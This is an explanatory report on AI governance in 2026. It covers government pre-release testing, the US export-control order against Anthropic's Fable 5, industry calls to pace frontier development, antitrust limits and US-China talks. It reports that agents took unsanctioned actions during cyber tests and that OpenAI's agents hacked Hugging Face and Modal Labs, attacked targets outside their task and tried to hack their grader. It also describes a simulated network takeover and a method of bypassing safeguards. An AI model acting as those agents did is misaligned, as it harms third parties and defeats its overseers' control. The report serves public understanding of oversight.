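The laws in Europe and the American states set rules for every developer within their scope, but governments have also dealt with developers individually. British and American institutes test new models by agreement with the companies. The tests inform officials, but developers still decide whether to release the models. In June 2026 the US government went further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and asking OpenAI to hold back a launch, although no statute defined when a model was too dangerous to release.

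### How testing before release works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both depend on developers' cooperation. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

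Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers learn that its safeguards work, but not what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests models for misuse, effects on society, the ability to act autonomously and the strength of safeguards. The trade association techUK (2024) said the institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and treats its results as early warnings, not as verdicts that a model is "safe" or "unsafe".

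Neither institute can delay a release under these arrangements. A developer that receives an alarming result can fix the problem, release the model anyway or stop cooperating. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. One argument for voluntary testing is that companies may share more, and share it earlier, with testers who cannot punish them, although the least careful developer is also the most likely to refuse to take part.

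Testing can itself be dangerous. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in late July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents reached real systems, though AISI found no resulting harm. Testers had given the agents tools and internet access and reduced their safeguards, which makes a test more informative but an escape more serious.

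### What testers found in Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected users access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tests by UK AISI supported that judgement. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

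The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, which centred on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its ability to attack that equipment was not tested.

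### A joint test and an international network

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the testers had less than two weeks to examine it before anyone could download it. If the results were alarming, the institutes could warn companies to strengthen their defences, but neither government had an obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its model.

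Both institutes belong to a network that grew out of the promise leaders made in Seoul. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, hoping to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

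A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a focus on the science of testing, and puts more weight on public trust as a condition for adopting AI. The narrower aim may be easier to sustain, because governments can agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about regulation.

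The network finished its first guide to good practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, and recording the settings so that others can compare results. Comparable results are useful for any agreement that depends on a shared threshold. If one country's institute gives a model ten times as long to attempt a task as another's does, the two may disagree about whether the model is dangerous. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the largest budget the institute allowed.

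### The executive order on testing

The Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI, but the hacking abilities of the model Mythos alarmed some federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In May the President was due to sign an order on reviewing models before release, but he cancelled the signing that day because he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of" America's lead over China, CIO Dive reported.

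He signed a version on 2 June. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
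3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Some officials had wanted to make testing compulsory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, secured both the voluntary framework and a shorter testing period.

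The order also defines danger narrowly, as exceptional hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that tried to evade human control, unless the model also had that ability. CAISI can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but those agreements are voluntary too.

### How Anthropic came to withdraw Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to block all foreign nationals from using either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.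 In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, could get around Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks, giving the government's side, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

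Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing special. It found that several older, less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The public evidence favors Anthropic, but much of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published an evaluation that would allow a comparison.

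Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a way to judge such cases, which the company is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon method would score low on the first two by Anthropic's account, but high on at least the first by Sacks's. A common scale would show where they disagree, but they would still need a tester they both trusted.

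The dispute ended after 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises. The promises resemble the voluntary commitments of 2023, but the government has now shown that it can shut down the company's best product.

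The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, even though they had no part in the dispute and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

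Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June. The Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from every country. The Department also cited a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who asks a model questions never sees its weights or code. The Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival might send the model huge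 numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished computer program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority at least plausible, because an answer that would help someone mount a cyberattack might be controlled technology. That theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports banning the whole model only if the company's filters do not work, and the two sides disputed whether they did. One company sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

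Members of Congress from both parties also objected. Four of them asked in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), what standard the Department had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Department's export control bureau, said the government had based the decision on its own assessment of the risks and had not needed a review by other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, criticised a growing habit of making policy through private letters to individual companies.

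One argument for acting without a public process is that such a process takes months, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have done so in the meantime. The need for speed is a better reason for issuing a temporary order than for not explaining it afterwards.

### Voluntary testing after Fable

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after making many changes during its talks with officials.

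OpenAI said the government had given it approval. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that companies did not need permission. The executive order does not require it. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process, and a company that had watched Fable disappear overnight would have reason to cooperate.

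The administration showed its testing framework to companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to do well on them. It is harder to justify hiding which models the government reviews or what happens when one fails.

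Sources who had heard the details told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August adds that developers would store a model securely during the review, limit their employees' access and log who used it. Excluding open models spares researchers and small companies a burden, but a developer cannot withdraw an open model as Anthropic withdrew Fable. The White House accord of September 2026 added more voluntary commitments.

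### Should government be able to block a model?

Days before the Fable order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law that would let the government stop a model's release. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because the risks were too unclear to write good rules, but that Mythos had convinced him they were now clear enough. He compared the system he wanted to aircraft certification.

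| | Executive order of June 2026 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary | Mandatory above a compute threshold |
| Dangers tested | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three |
| Who tests | Federal agencies | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects |
| If a model fails | No new power to stop it | Government can block or reverse its release |

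OpenAI published its own blueprint on 3 June. It proposed a federal framework, a stronger CAISI and a wider programme to help society withstand AI-related threats. It also argued that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI progress, MLex reports.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. As with SB 53, a threshold that exempts most small developers partly answers the first charge, though a failed test could still delay a newcomer at the frontier by several months. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Amodei conceded that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.

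The Fable order raised a harder problem for the proposal. The government had blocked a model it considered dangerous, and Anthropic, which had asked for the government to have such a power, said officials had misused it. Anthropic replied that it wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Amodei had also called for protection against political favouritism and for limiting the power to the four dangers. These conditions would have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence and would have given Anthropic something to appeal against. They cannot guarantee that officials will judge a company they dislike fairly, and much would therefore depend on how independent the testers were.

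R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a more practical objection to the government's method. Export controls depend on physical points where officials can check goods, and software has none. A licensing law could instead regulate the developer directly, at least if the developer is American and does not release its model weights.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a dispute that began earlier in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on national security grounds. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw the end of the Fable episode as a fragile truce, but the legal fight continued.

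The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

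The government's best argument is that voters can remove the officials who command the armed forces but did not choose Anthropic's executives, and that a commander needs to know a supplier will not change or disable a system during an operation. Anthropic's case rests on the risk that officials will misuse their power. Amodei wrote that an army of automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and that AI could assemble a detailed picture of every citizen's life from widely available information. He argued that existing law did not anticipate either possibility.

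Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Fable order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which encouraged suspicions that the government was punishing the company. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against those suspicions, though it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

The appeals ruling may also make safety rules harder to follow. The EU's Code and the American state laws call for developers to monitor their models and respond when something goes wrong, and the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to switch Fable off. If a similar ability makes a company a security risk as a military supplier, developers that want defence contracts have a reason to give up some of the control that regulators want them to keep.

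## Companies' calls for a joint slowdown, June to November 2026

While the US government was working out how to control individual models, the companies that build them began asking for a way to slow down together. Anthropic raised the idea in June 2026. By mid-September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, had welcomed it. At the end of November, the companies still had no joint limit, though Anthropic had delayed one of its own models.

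### A letter about DNA and a statement about pausing

In early June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records of what they sold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The letter did not ask for a slowdown. Sellers already do some screening voluntarily, and several of them also signed. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer (Quartz, 2026).

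AI companies could easily agree on this, because the new duty would fall on another industry and would not change who was ahead in AI. It would still be a useful safeguard, since a novice who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still has to get the material.

On 4 June Anthropic went much further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company said this had not happened yet, but published figures on how much of its own work Claude was doing:

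- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026.
- In a recurring test, a model has to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.
- At 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

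Claude seems to be very good at reaching goals that others set but less good at choosing them. Another copy of Claude judged the proposed next steps, which is a further reason for caution. Anthropic argued that being good at reaching set goals could be enough to speed up progress a lot, because most AI research consists of small improvements rather than brilliant ideas.

It concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. For a pause to work, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. If such a system existed, Anthropic "expect[ed]" to slow down or pause when others verifiably did.

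This was a prediction, not a promise, and it depended on a system nobody had built. But it was consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to stop alone. The company argued that a pause by one developer would only change who was in the lead.

OpenAI's blueprint of 3 June had instead left the rules to elected governments. The companies' leaders sounded more alike two weeks later, when Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France, and warned that frontier AI was too consequential for the companies to govern alone, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026).

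### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reports that the agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down so that society had time to prepare for what the models could do.

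In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". He said they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. He linked to an investigation by the evaluator METR.

The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is strong evidence that agents can behave this way and that a leading developer failed to contain them. It is much weaker evidence for Amodei's timetable, which depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defenders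 prepare. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

### The employees' petition

A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The petition began with 1,224 signatures and had 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

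Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reproduces a count of the early signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Number of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 10% | 546 |
| OpenAI | About 3% | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2% | 199 |

These are small minorities, but they include many of the people in charge of the research. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX was conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies, and Altman said OpenAI helped shape its wording.

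Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Other people thought the petition was too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the wording had to be vague to get so many important people to sign.

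He is probably right, but vague wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Both people who wanted to slow down that autumn and people who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could sign. The petition shows broad support for preparing to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of when the signatories would do it.

### What OpenAI committed to in September

On 9 September, OpenAI said it would slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Its safety policy already required this, but the Future of Life Institute had pointed out that the policy also lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to competitors.

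The statement's proposals for working with others included more that was new. OpenAI offered to develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support", starting with how they monitor their models. It also wanted governments to agree on shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Lehane did not propose a number for any of these standards.

OpenAI also called for a law requiring developers to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. Under such a law, Australia might not have waited months to learn that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website. In California, OpenAI endorsed four bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one that would require DNA sellers to follow federal screening standards. It had not supported some of these bills before, and said it had changed its mind because of the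 recent jump in AI capabilities.

OpenAI had isolated its research systems more strictly. For its new Astra model, it had begun monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before wider internal use. These steps are directly relevant to what went wrong in July, but they are safeguards for running a powerful model. A company can adopt all of them without slowing its work on the next one.

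### Amodei's three steps

Three days later, Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. In January he had considered a slowdown practically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). Amodei said he had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI development had accelerated drastically since about the summer, as AI took over more of the work of building AI.

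He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take long enough to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He did not mean that companies should stop training models. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen in order.

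| Step | What Anthropic promised | What it wanted from other companies | What it wanted from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | To give outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's | The same access | A law requiring it |
| Coordination among democracies | Nothing by itself | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Support where the law makes cooperation difficult |
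| Global coordination | Nothing by itself | Nothing specific | An attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states, including on verification |

Anthropic's only firm promise was therefore to let outsiders monitor it. That could make compliance with a later limit easier to check, but it did not slow the company down. Puel called the unilateral measures modest.

Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk responded favourably too, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Neither man's reply included a limit on how fast his company would develop its models.

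### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Anthropic first slowed its own development in the autumn. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

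He also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five principles:

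1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and undergo audits.
3. They admit embedded evaluators.
4. They observe a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. They pace the frontier of AI more generally.

Amodei wants the speed limit to be a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait.

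The statistician Olle Häggström sharply criticized the shorter wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says he would stop the car. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but now put the proposed speed at 85 km/h.

A rough calculation supports his complaint. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. These are upper estimates of the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic's own wait makes more sense as a trial of the rule than as a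 slowdown.

The six-week delay is better evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back alone. Unlike the promises in Anthropic's safety policy, it did not depend on what competitors did. But it was a single decision, and the company could have reversed it at any time.

In the dispute over state laws, Amodei wanted a federal law that mainly set a minimum and left states free to go further in most areas. He also thought a company that complied should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but considered even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate". On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

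### What competitors may lawfully agree

If Anthropic and OpenAI signed an agreement to slow down, they might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. One of these is an agreement to limit output, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks a lot like one.

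He examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme.

| Arrangement | What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
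| A shared auditor | Each company has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test holds back another's product |
| A formal agreement | The companies promise each other to pause | Highest, because a court might find it illegal per se |

A written commitment, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work by reassuring each company that the others had stopped. They would also make the pause legally dangerous, because they would help to prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

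Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might see catastrophic AI risk differently, since most of the potential victims are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it could have to pay three times the damage.

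Exchanging information is easier to defend legally because it does not by itself limit what anyone produces. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information under the agreement they signed. A company that learned of a danger this way could decide on its own to hold back a similar model, but if two companies promised each other to do so, their promise would fall in the third row of the table. Felstead argues that uncertainty about the law discourages some cooperation that courts would probably allow.

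The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance could explain when the agencies would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at a specified threshold, because complying with that law would not be a conspiracy. Amodei's proposed speed limit would work this way.

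A broad exemption would be much more controversial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Both concerns are reasons to prefer a law that sets the limit itself over one that lets competitors negotiate it in private.

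### Does a slowdown suit the companies that ask for it?

Anthropic was doing very well when it called for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before the June statement. Karpf argues that it was winning the race by September, and a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep the leader ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

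*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

Self-interest does not fully explain Anthropic's support for a slowdown. If a slowdown mainly helped Anthropic, its competitors would have good reason to oppose it, yet Altman and Musk welcomed it. Amodei also wants a law to require embedded evaluators, and a law could include the penalties that Karpf finds missing. A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else. Still, Anthropic's sacrifices so far have been small. According to Parekh, its share price was up about 8% in early trading after the announcement of the delay and the 14-day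 wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors were not alarmed.

### Rivals that keep going

A company or country that refused to join a slowdown would gain on those that joined. A developer three months behind the leader could make up about half the gap during a six-week delay. Anthropic acknowledged this in June, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. For this reason, it insisted on verification and kept its own first steps short.

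In the United States, the worry is mostly about China. Axios reports that developers and policymakers fear losing the lead as Chinese models with downloadable weights close the gap. Amodei shares this fear, which is partly why he opposes a pause. He proposes combining a slower pace with strict export controls, which would hold China back while American companies took more care. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

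The plan would ask China to cooperate on safety while denying it the chips it needs to catch up. China regularly objects to these export controls at the United Nations, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that the slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead. But a country that is catching up quickly has little reason to accept limits, so by slowing China's progress, the controls might also give it a reason to negotiate.

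Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances, among other things. Bauschard also questions whether the United States could control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Like Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence, this makes winning the race alone look less attractive, though not to a government that expects AI to be both decisive in war and controllable.

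Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the petition, thinks an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone. Such an agreement would cover most frontier developers and leave far fewer parties to verify than a global treaty would.

### Is the danger real enough?

Others doubt that there is a problem to solve. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, compared Anthropic's June statement to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. No company paused, and the group observed that three years later AI had become far more capable and "humans are still around". American unemployment was only 4.3%, despite predictions that AI would eliminate jobs.

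The group is right that earlier warnings did not come true, and Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have been premature. But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about systems that can do things earlier ones could not. The group published its criticism in early June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A better argument for doubting the need for a joint slowdown is that AI progress may slow down by itself. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rising trends it had measured might flatten, perhaps because training cannot teach a model good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. It considered this unlikely, since none of its measurements had levelled off yet. If progress does slow by itself, a system for coordinating a slowdown would go unused, and the world would have wasted the modest resources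 spent building it.

An actual slowdown would do much more harm than preparing for one. It would delay medical and economic benefits that Amodei himself expects to be enormous. It could also hurt people who have never used a chatbot, since roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. These harms are a good reason to demand strong evidence before slowing down, but a much weaker reason to refuse to prepare, and the petition had asked only for preparation.

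## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

If American companies slowed AI development together, Chinese developers could carry on, and only an agreement that included the Chinese government could change that. The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious events involving AI. They have said very little in public about how the channel will work.

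### Geneva and Lima

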